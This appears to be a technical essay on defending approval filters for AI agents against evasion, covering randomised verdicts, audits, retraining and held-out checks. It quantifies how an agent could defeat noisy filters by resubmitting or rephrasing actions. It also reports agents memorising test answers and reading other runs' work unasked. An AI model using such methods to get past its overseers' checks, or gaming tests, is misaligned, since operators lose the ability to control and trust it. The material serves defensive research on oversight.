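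The easiest way to remove the noise is to repeat a request and go by the majority of the verdicts. If the filter draws fresh noise each time, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the majority of *k* verdicts is wrong with probability at most

exp(−2*k*(½ − *ρ*)²).

For 99% confidence, this gives 15 repeats at *ρ* = 0.1 and 58 at *ρ* = 0.3. The inequality overestimates the number needed, and an exact calculation gives only 5 and 31. An agent can use even fewer submissions on average by stopping early. At *ρ* = 0.3, if it stops as soon as one verdict leads the other by six, it needs about 15 submissions on average and still reaches 99% confidence.

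*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that repetition rescues any search of this kind, as long as *ρ* stays below 0.5 for every request. If a search needs *q* queries with reliable verdicts and fails with probability at most *δ*, a version that repeats each query needs

8*q* ln(*q*/*δ*) ÷ (1 − 2*ρ*)²

queries and fails with probability at most 2*δ*.

Searches designed for noise need far fewer queries than this formula gives. In the paper's experiments, reconstructing a linear classifier with 64 features took 900 queries without noise and 36,546 when the classifier reversed 40% of its answers (*ρ* = 0.4). The formula gives about two million for *δ* = 0.01. At this noise level, each verdict carries at most 0.03 bit of information, so even a perfectly efficient search would need 34 times as many queries as without noise. This one needed 41 times as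 many. At Amazon's prices, the cost rose from 9 cents to $3.65.

An agent has fewer chances to retry a rejected request, because it would usually reach Codex's limit of three consecutive rejections long before its fifteenth attempt.

### Noise fixed by a secret key

An operator can fix the noise for each request so that an agent gains nothing by repeating the request exactly. The filter combines the request with a secret key, applies a hash function and treats the result as a random number. If the number falls in the lowest tenth of its range, the filter reverses the verdict. The same request always produces the same number, but an agent without the key can't predict which verdicts the filter will reverse.

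Diffix, a commercial system that answers statistical questions about confidential databases, uses this type of noise. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) explains that part of the noise depends only on the conditions in a question, such as an age of 34. A given condition adds the same noise in every question, so averaging the answers doesn't remove it.

Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, got around this protection partly by asking the same question in logically equivalent forms, each of which drew new noise. In four real datasets, they could infer a private attribute for at least 93% of the people with 93% to 97% accuracy, using a median of 304 questions per person. A faster version needed at most 32 questions and was 92% accurate, but worked on only 55% of the people. The attack also exploited the fact that some of Diffix's noise depended on the confidential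 records and so leaked information about them. A filter need not share this weakness.

An agent can easily produce equivalent requests by renaming a file, reordering a command's options or writing a short script that does the same thing. Each version gets its own noise, so 15 versions can reveal as much as 15 repeats of one request with fresh noise, provided that the filter would give them all the same verdict without noise.

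The operator can respond by hashing a simplified form of the request, such as an upload's destination and contents without its file name. The agent can still draw new noise by changing any detail that is hashed. But if the operator removes too much, requests that deserve different verdicts share the same noise. For example, if the hash covers only the destination and happens to trigger a reversal, the filter will accept the sales report with the home addresses and reject the corrected version without them.

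Keyed noise also makes every false rejection permanent. An honest agent can't get the action approved by resubmitting it, as it could with fresh noise, so it has to change irrelevant details until the filter accepts. This rewards the same habit that produces evasions.

A more modest use of the same idea seems safer. If a reviewing model's verdicts naturally vary, the operator can store the first verdict on a request and reuse it for identical requests until the user says something new. This stops the agent from retrying the same request to get a different verdict, without adding any errors.

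### False acceptances and false rejections

Reversing a rejection is much more dangerous than reversing an acceptance. Reversing a tenth of all verdicts at random would raise the miss rate of Codex's reviewer on synthetic overeager actions from 9.7% to 17.8%. If each submission were randomised independently, an agent could also resubmit an action that the reviewer would otherwise always catch, and it would pass within 3 attempts 27% of the time and within 10 attempts 65% of the time.

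Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, show that randomness can make a defence less secure than its deterministic version. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible in defences against attackers who know the model's internals. An agent usually lacks that knowledge, but it doesn't need to understand the filter to benefit from retrying when acceptances are random.

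Few operators would let harmful actions through at random, so the filter would have to randomly reject acceptable ones instead. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, reversing 10% of the 713 acceptances would add about 71 false rejections to the 7 real ones. Only about one rejection in eleven would then indicate a fault in the action, so an honest agent would have good reason to resubmit it unchanged instead of looking for a problem to fix. The agent would also receive more than 5 rejections in every 50 reviews, over half of Codex's limit. In Claude Code, it would reach the limit of 20 rejections per session after about 180 reviewed requests.

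This one-sided noise also conceals less. A false rejection can mislead the agent, but an acceptance is always genuine, so a single acceptance settles the question. If the filter falsely rejects acceptable requests with probability *ρ*, a verdict can carry up to

log₂[1 + (1 − *ρ*) *ρ*^(*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*))]

bits. The table compares the two schemes, with fresh noise for each request:

| Chance of reversal | Both verdicts: bits | Both verdicts: repeats for 99% confidence | Acceptances only: bits | Acceptances only: repeats for 99% confidence |
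|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 5 | 0.76 | 2 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 31 | 0.50 | 4 |

At a false-rejection rate of 10%, for example, an acceptable request has only a 1% chance of being falsely rejected twice in a row. For an agent doing ordinary work at the snapshot's rejection rate, one-sided noise reduces the average information per verdict from 0.08 bit to about 0.03 bit. But such an agent was already learning little, and it would suffer all the disruption from the false rejections.

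### Switching between two filters

An operator with two different filters can add uncertainty by choosing one of them at random for each request. Both try to give the right verdict, so the agent meets randomness only where they disagree. Vorobeychik and Li worked out how well an observer can copy such a mixture. Suppose filter A judges a request with probability *p* and filter B judges it otherwise, and they disagree on a share *D* of requests. With unlimited data, the observer's best copy still gives the wrong verdict on a share

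*D* × min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

of requests. The best the observer can do is to copy the filter that the operator uses more often. The copy is then wrong when the operator uses the other filter and the two disagree. The formula holds for two filters but not for more.

The operator has to weigh this protection against ordinary mistakes. If A is wrong on a share *e*_A of requests and B on a smaller share *e*_B, Vorobeychik and Li have the operator maximise

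*β* × *D* × min(*p*, 1 − *p*) − (1 − *β*) × [*p* *e*_A + (1 − *p*) *e*_B]

where *β*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on resisting reverse engineering. Their Theorem 3.1 states that an even split is best if *βD* is greater than (1 − *β*)(*e*_A − *e*_B), and that using only the better filter is best if it is smaller.

Suppose A is wrong on 10% of requests and B on 5%, and they disagree on 12%. The last two columns show the value of the expression in percentage points, where a higher value is better:

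| Share of requests judged by A | Error of the observer's copy | Error of the filters | Value at *β* = 0.30 | Value at *β* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | −3.50 | −3.75 |
| A quarter | 3% | 6.25% | −3.48 | −3.94 |
| Half | 6% | 7.5% | −3.45 | −4.13 |

At a weight of 0.30 the even split is best, and at 0.25 using B alone is best. A mix between these two is never the best choice, because each extra percentage point of A brings the same benefit and the same harm until *p* reaches one half, so if the first point is worth adding, the rest are too. Beyond one half, the copy becomes more accurate again while the filters keep getting worse.

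Vorobeychik and Li also modelled what an attacker does with the copy. In a targeted attack, the attacker finds an input that gets past one of the two filters. The attack fails only if the operator happens to use the other filter and the two disagree about that input. The best defence is to use each filter half the time, however accurate each one is. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − *D*/2, which is 94% in the example. If the attacker can find an input that both filters miss, switching doesn't help. Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs at once, the operator should in most cases use the better filter alone.

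An agent trying to get one particular action accepted is closer to the targeted attacker. But this defence is less effective when the filters are accurate. Wherever two filters disagree, at least one is wrong, so *D* can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Vorobeychik and Li found the same effect in tests on Enron emails. They trained two classifiers on separate halves of the features and switched between them at random, which made the mixture much harder to copy. With more training data, the classifiers became more alike and most of the advantage disappeared.

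Approval filters can disagree even less on ordinary traffic. If two reviewers each reject about 1% of requests, they can disagree on at most 2%, and an even split between them leaves the copy wrong on at most 1%. An operator with the resources to run both reviewers on every request could instead require both to accept. In the example, this would reduce the success of an attack aimed at one filter from 94% to 88%, but it would also cause more false alarms. The agent could then use the joint verdicts to search for an action that both reviewers miss.

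### Noise in the classifier's input

Most experiments add the noise to a classifier's input or internal calculations rather than to its answer. For an image, this can mean a tiny random change to every pixel before classification. The change rarely affects the label of a clear case, but it can easily flip the label of an image near the decision boundary, where searches make most of their queries.

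In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) added noise that changed the label of only 2.1% of ordinary images, but of about 25% of the images that four label-only searches submitted. To disturb the searches as much by reversing answers at random, an operator would also have to reverse a quarter of the answers to ordinary users.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested input noise mainly against searches that receive confidence scores, which are usually more efficient than searches with labels alone. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, added the noise to the values that a network computes in its hidden layers. The table gives one result from each paper, without and with the noise:

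| Defence | Search | Accuracy on ordinary images | Images that withstood the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, Byun and colleagues | HopSkipJump, labels only | 76.1% → 75.5% | 0.4% → 91.6% |
| Hidden-layer noise, Nguyen and colleagues | SignFlip, labels only | 97.7% → 92.1% | 20.5% → 82.5% |
| Input noise, Qin and colleagues | Square, with scores | 96.6% → 93.6% | 2% → 11.6% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences because the classifiers, image collections and limits on changes differ. Qin and colleagues also let the searcher average over repeated queries, which partly explains their weaker result. In their test, the noise raised the average successful search from 137 queries to 762. When they trained the classifier to tolerate noise and added more of it, accuracy fell to 92.4%, but 37.8% of the images withstood the search, and successful searches took 1,207 queries on average.

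The strongest results for randomised verdicts come from tests against searches designed for reliable answers. When Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, reversed 5% of a handwritten-digit classifier's answers, the smallest changes that could fool it became almost four times as large for HopSkipJump, a search of this kind. They then redesigned the search to estimate the noise around each point and make only as many extra queries as it needs there. The new search found changes as small as those found without noise, using only about a third more queries than the original. Against several published defences that rely on randomness, the new search did as well as HopSkipJump does against an undefended classifier, although it could need a million queries when the noise was strong.

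Repeating a query and averaging the answers also helps a searcher that can make many queries. Byun and colleagues had HopSkipJump query each image 20 times and take the majority answer. With 200,000 queries, it succeeded on 46.6% of images, compared with 31.0% without voting. But with 10,000 queries, a vote of five did worse than no voting, because voting left too few steps for the search. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues with 10,000 queries, averaging over 10 repeats reduced the share of images that withstood the Square search from 58.4% to 23.1% with hidden-layer noise, and from 27.1% to 3.2% with input noise.

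Making the answers almost random near the boundary is not a full solution either. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* tested a defence that does this by drawing a slightly different linear classifier for every query. Searches that concentrate near the boundary failed, but a learner that queried random points and averaged the results could still reconstruct the classifier. It needed at most 10,000 queries to reach an error of about 0.1, and about 10 million to reach 0.001.

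*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes distorting the confidence scores to mislead the search, without using randomness, because averaging removes noise. The most likely label never changes, so ordinary users lose no accuracy. This can't protect an approval filter that returns only accept or reject, because there are no scores to distort. Nguyen and colleagues tested an earlier defence of this type against SignFlip, which uses only labels, and it made almost no difference (20.4% of images withstood the search with the defence, compared with 20.5% without it).

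An agent usually has too few attempts to average away much noise, so noise near the boundary might slow it more than it slows a search for adversarial images. Randomly changing a command's characters could turn it into a different command, so an operator would have to vary something else, such as the wording of the reviewer's instructions. The noise would also make the filter accept some borderline harmful actions it would otherwise reject, and an agent could find these by resubmitting rejected actions.

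### Random audits

In a random audit, a human or a stronger model re-examines a random sample of the actions the filter accepted. The agent can't predict which actions the auditor will examine, so it can't be sure an evasion will go unnoticed. Unlike noise, an audit doesn't require anyone to give a verdict they believe is wrong. Acceptable actions still go through unless the auditor makes a mistake.

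If the auditor examines a share *a* of accepted actions and recognises a share *c* of the evasions among them, the probability of catching at least one of *k* evasions is

1 − (1 − *ac*)^*k*.

| Share of accepted actions audited | Evasions the auditor recognises | Chance of catching a single evasion | Chance of catching at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 60% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 0.7% | 13% |
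| 20% | 90% | 18% | 98% |

The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers blocked. An auditor with only a few actions to examine would probably do better, but the table shows how much detection depends on the auditor's attention. It also shows that audits work mainly against repeated evasion, since an agent that needs to get only one harmful action past the filter will usually escape a 5% audit.

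Auditing 5% of the 713 acceptances in the Codex snapshot would add about 36 reviews in 10,000 actions. One-sided noise at 10% would falsely reject about 71 actions in the same traffic and would catch no harmful action that the filter missed.

Auditing actions before they run mathematically resembles switching between two filters, where the auditor is the better filter. Auditing 5% of actions makes the filter's boundary barely harder to copy, because the copy would be wrong on at most 5% of the cases where the filter and auditor disagree. The benefit comes from the evasions the auditor catches. Vorobeychik and Li's rule, which is to split evenly between filters or not at all, doesn't apply here because their model ignores the cost of running each filter. A human or large model may be affordable for auditing 5% of actions but too expensive for half.

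Auditing an action before it runs can prevent harm, but a human reviewer makes the agent wait, and the delay may reveal which requests the auditor examined. Auditing it afterwards causes no delay but can't bring back a deleted database or recall a leaked file. An operator could therefore audit irreversible actions beforehand and the rest afterwards.

The sampling rate can vary between types of proposal. Codex continued by another route after only 4 of the rejections in the snapshot, so an auditor could examine every accepted revision and randomly sample only the first proposals.

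## Retraining the filter and keeping a check the agent never sees

Randomised verdicts and audits leave the filter's gaps open, so an evasion that works today will probably still work next month. An operator can close the gaps by retraining the filter on actions it wrongly approved. To find those actions, and to notice when they become more common, the operator needs a held-out check, a second check whose verdicts never reach the agent or its training.

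### Retraining on successful evasions

Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy that Lowd and Meek found against spammers who add innocent words to their messages. In a preliminary experiment, they split 10,000 recent emails into two halves. In one half, they disguised each spam message by adding words from a list of 1,000, one at a time, until it got past the filter. If 100 words weren't enough, they kept the original message. They added several copies of this half to the original training emails, retrained the filters, and tested them on the other half. The table compares the amount of spam blocked with what the original filter blocked when nobody disguised anything:

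| Filter and word list | Original filter, disguised spam | Retrained filter, disguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, first good words found | −62.5% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes, best good words | −87.2% | +1.4% |
| Maximum entropy, first good words found | −99.8% | +0.3% |
| Maximum entropy, best good words | −99.9% | −0.15% |

The disguises in the retest used the same word lists as the retraining, so the experiment shows that retraining makes a known list useless. It doesn't test how well the filter would work against a new list. Lowd and Meek could only "assume (and hope!)" that filters retrain faster than spammers find new words.

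Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a modern version at the Chinese company Sangfor, whose guard model screens users' questions to chatbots and the chatbots' answers. When staff confirm a new kind of harmful request that the guard let through, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system retrains the guard. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, about 2 of them human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months the system closed 14 of 15 gaps. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor examples.

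The retrained guard also did well on reproductions of three published attacks that it had not seen in training, so it had learned more than the examples it was trained on. But nobody in these tests searched for a new way past the updated guard.

### False alarms and reopened gaps

A filter retrained to reject disguised actions may also reject the acceptable actions they resemble. If an agent hides home addresses in the body of a long email to get them out, careless retraining could produce a filter that blocks long emails.

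Ming and colleagues measured this effect with requests for help with gambling. The original guard caught 43% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones. After retraining on only the new examples it had misclassified or classified with low confidence, it caught 90% and flagged 8.8%. When the training set also included some examples the guard already handled well, it caught 99% and flagged 1.5%.

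Spammers can cause such false alarms on purpose. Graham-Cumming describes tests in which researchers added common English words to the spam used for training. The share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, because the filter had learned to associate ordinary words with spam. An agent that surrounds its harmful actions with routine steps could unintentionally have the same effect on a filter.

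Retraining can also make a filter miss threats it had learned to catch. Sangfor's system therefore retrains from the base model on all the data it has kept from earlier rounds, and doesn't release an update if performance on any earlier threat falls by more than 5 points.

In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) alternately updated a guard for agent actions and an attacker that read every rejection message, four times each. The guard's first two updates cut the attacker's success rate, averaged over all attacker versions, from 51.0% to 32.7%, but the next two brought no further improvement. Each later version of the attacker beat the current guard in only one to three more of the 65 test cases than its predecessor did. Against the guard's third update, an older attacker did better than the newest one. The researchers therefore chose the guard's second update for use, not its fourth.

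On new scenarios, the attacker succeeded 31.1% of the time against a guard trained on a mixture of old and new attackers, and 36.2% against one trained only on the latest attacker. Training also removed most of the added risk of explaining rejections. Before training, attacks succeeded 39.3% of the time when the guard gave reasons and 30.3% when it sent a fixed message. Each trained guard came from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

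### Which side changes faster

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) shows that the outcome between a filter and the people trying to evade it depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can tailor their emails to it. If the filter retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, they need emails that will still work after the filter has adapted to them.

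A simple model makes the race concrete. Suppose agents take an average time *L* to find a new gap after the operator closes the last one, and the operator takes an average time *T* to close it. A usable gap is then open for a share

*T* ÷ (*L* + *T*)

of the time. If *L* is 48 hours, retraining in 20 hours leaves a gap open 29% of the time, and retraining in 65 hours leaves one open 58% of the time. But *T* also includes the time before anybody notices the gap. If that takes two weeks, the figures rise to 88% and 89%, and faster retraining makes almost no difference.

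An agent can adapt within a session in minutes, so no retraining schedule can keep up with it. Retraining works better against evasions that an agent has stored in memory or learned in training. If an operator replaces the filter after the agent's training ends, some of what the agent learned becomes obsolete, and the model's weights can't change until the next training run. But the new filter will probably share some of the old one's gaps, just as most of the malicious apps in tests by McFadden and colleagues got past a detector that differed from the one used for practice.

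Automatic updates also depend on detecting the problem. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a guard that needed a median of two update steps to reach its best defence against a new attack, but it starts learning only when an input looks unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it on six new threats, two of them never triggered an update because the requests looked ordinary. Evasions of an approval filter will often look ordinary too, so the operator needs a separate way to find them.

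### Why a reused test stops measuring

An operator could measure evasion with a fixed set of test cases, but the test loses its value if its results guide later changes. Machine-learning competitions, such as those on Kaggle, have long had this problem. Participants submit predictions for cases whose answers the organisers keep secret. A public leaderboard shows scores on some of those cases during the competition, and the rest determine the final ranking. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that comparing the two scores frequently reveals significant overfitting, meaning participants have fitted their predictions to the public cases instead of the underlying problem.

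Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how to climb a leaderboard without learning anything about the problem. Suppose the public score depends on *n* yes/no answers. A participant submits *k* sets of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote on each case. Every set that the participant keeps agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount of order

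√(*k*/*n*).

For this attack the excess is roughly 0.23 × √(*k*/*n*). With 4,000 cases, 100 submissions raise the score to about 54%, and 400 raise it to about 57%. On new cases, the same method of guessing is still right half the time.

Coding agents can overfit without being told to. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked Codex and Claude Code to improve a program that identifies Quran verses in transcripts, and scored the program on examples the agents could see. In each of three runs, Codex wrote 19 to 41 verse numbers into its program, largely as memorised answers. Claude Code wrote none, and its error score was about ten times as high. The researchers then added a held-out test set, told both agents about it, stopped showing the expected answers, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers disappeared, and Codex no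 longer had a tenfold lead when scored on the held-out examples. The researchers made all four changes at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder limits feedback by reporting a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a fixed margin *η*. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a participant can see at most about 1/*η* improvements, however many submissions they make. This leaves few possible sequences of feedback, and so little information that a participant could use to overfit.

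With a suitable margin, the reported best score differs from the true one by at most an amount of order

(log(*kn*) ÷ *n*)^(1/3).

With 4,000 cases, increasing the submissions from 100 to 10,000 makes √(*k*/*n*) ten times larger but this bound only about 11% larger. No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k* ÷ *n*), so the Ladder is fairly close to the best possible.

The guarantee weakens if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Copies of an agent that share what they learn weaken the guarantee in the same way.

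In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested an even stricter version on AI research agents, telling them only whether each new model had improved on the best so far. On all eight datasets, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, their results on the test they queried were within 1.9 percentage points of their results on hidden data. The experiment shows that one-bit answers can limit overfitting but still give an agent enough information to make real progress.

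Overfitting is less common in practice than the theory allows. Bertran and colleagues cite an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) summarises studies in which image classifiers lost 3% to 15% accuracy on newly built test sets, mostly because the new images differed somewhat from the old ones. Overfitting is more likely when someone tries to exploit the test. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the test examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 recorded results were more than 10% better on those examples than on hidden data.

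### Measuring adaptation to the filter

An operator can apply the same idea to an approval filter by having the held-out check judge a random sample of accepted actions each week and recording the share it finds harmful. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this design to study training against a language-model judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different model family regrades the model's answers, and the researchers track the share of requirements that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge marks as unmet.

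The training judge can become less reliable as the model learns. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a training run in which a weak medical judge credited the model with meeting requirements it had not met. These errors rose from 39% to 65% of newly credited requirements. A strong judge showed no such trend.

For an approval filter, the operator should also track the rejection rate. Let *v* be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of harmful actions among those accepted is then

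*vm* ÷ [*vm* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *f*)]

and the rejection rate is *v*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *v*)*f*. The table starts from *v* = 5%, *m* = 20% and no false alarms:

| What changes | Harmful share of accepted actions | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 4% |
| The agent learns to evade, and the miss rate doubles | 2.1% | 3% |
| The agent proposes twice as many harmful actions | 2.2% | 8% |
| The agent proposes half as many harmful actions | 0.5% | 2% |

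A rising harmful share with a steady or falling rejection rate therefore suggests that the agent is adapting to the filter. The rejection rate alone would be misleading, because it also falls when the agent behaves better.

Other possible explanations include a looser filter and new tasks that the filter handles badly. The operator can check for a looser filter by running the current one on a fixed set of old harmful actions. If it catches as many as before, the change must be in what the agent proposes. The operator can also clear the agent's stored memory. A drop in the harmful share afterwards would suggest that the agent had kept its evasions there.

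Small changes take many samples to detect. To tell a share *p*₁ from a share *p*₂ at 5% significance with 80% power, the operator needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

actions in each period. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.

| Change in the harmful share | Actions to check per period |
|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | about 770 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
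| 1% to 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

At the rate in the Codex snapshot, an agent would need to take about 32,000 actions to produce 2,300 that the reviewer accepted. A large company could reach that number easily, but a single user would get there slowly. Even when nothing has changed, about one comparison in 20 will look significant, so the operator should confirm a rise with a fresh sample before acting on it.

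The held-out check doesn't have to be perfect. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's curve by a constant but can't produce a trend in the wrong direction. But errors make a real trend harder to detect. If the check catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones, a rise in the share of harmful actions from 1% to 2% appears as a rise in the share flagged from 2.9% to 3.8%, and detecting it takes about 6,500 actions per period. A person who reviewed the flagged actions could remove most of the false alarms.

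### How the held-out check can leak

The check can measure how the agent adapts to the filter only if the agent can't also adapt to the check. The most obvious risk is that interventions reveal the check's verdicts, for example if the operator stops the agent whenever the check finds a harmful action. If 1% of checked actions are found harmful, each checked action then reveals about as much information as an average verdict from Codex's reviewer. The operator has to respond to something like a leaked password, but can often repair the damage without telling the agent. If the agent has to know, the operator can use one sample of actions to trigger interventions and a separate one only for measurement.

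Agents may also find the check's results. In experiments by Askarbekuly and colleagues, a Codex run read another run's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database, and Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs in its long-term memory. Nobody had told the agents to do either. The researchers solved the problem by giving each run a fresh copy of the project without the test data, instead of relying on instructions.

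Using the hidden check to choose between models also leaks information about it, but more slowly. Suppose a developer trains eight versions of an agent, measures each on 2,300 accepted actions, and releases the one with the lowest harmful share. If the true share is 1% for all eight, the chosen version's measured share will average about 0.7%, by luck alone. The developer can avoid this error by measuring the chosen version again on new actions. *AIRA_2* (2026), a system for AI research agents, uses separate data for search, final selection and testing, and hides the test results from both the agents and the program that directs them.

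Selection still exerts much less pressure than training. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with two people looking for a French speaker. One offers a reward in a message written in French, and the first person to translate it does speak French. The other announces in English a reward for saying a certain phrase in French, so people look the phrase up. Selecting with a held-out check resembles the first offer, and training against it resembles the second. But selection can't achieve much if good candidates are rare. If 1% of models are safe and these are twice as likely as the others to pass the check, only about 2% of the models that pass are safe. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure.

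A held-out check that shares a base model or training examples with the filter will probably miss the same actions, so an agent that evades the filter will also evade the check without ever seeing its verdicts. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes shortcuts that also succeed on held-out data because those data come from the same source. Even using a different judge may not be enough. *Checking the Checkers* cites a model that trained against one judge and learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge held in reserve. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this risk by using three judges from different companies and giving credit only when all three agree.

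The evasions that the held-out check finds are the best training data for the filter, but once the filter has learned from them, its verdicts show the agent part of what the check detects. After several rounds, the filter and the check may agree so closely that the check no longer finds anything new. An operator can delay this by retraining on newly written examples of the same fault, as Sangfor does, and by keeping some of the check's findings out of the training data. Eventually the operator will have to replace the check, and should run the old and new versions side by side for one period so that the change of check isn't mistaken for a change in the agent.
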